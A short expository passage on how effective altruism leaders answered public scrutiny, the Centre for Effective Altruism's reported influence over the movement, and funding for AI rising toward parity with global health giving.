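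Effective altruists responded that autumn by trying to explain themselves better. In the Khaleej Times article, Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said their ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the scrutiny as a chance to be more open, and was encouraged by attendance at a New York conference in October. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Gleiberman would dispute this picture, having found in 2023 that Robinson's organisation ran the main forum, chose who could attend the major conferences, funded university groups and cautioned members against giving interviews without consulting it first.

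Robinson also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health had received much more money for many years. That was true of past funding, but Coefficient Giving expected to commit about as much to AI in 2026 as GiveWell did to global health, so it may not be true for much longer.
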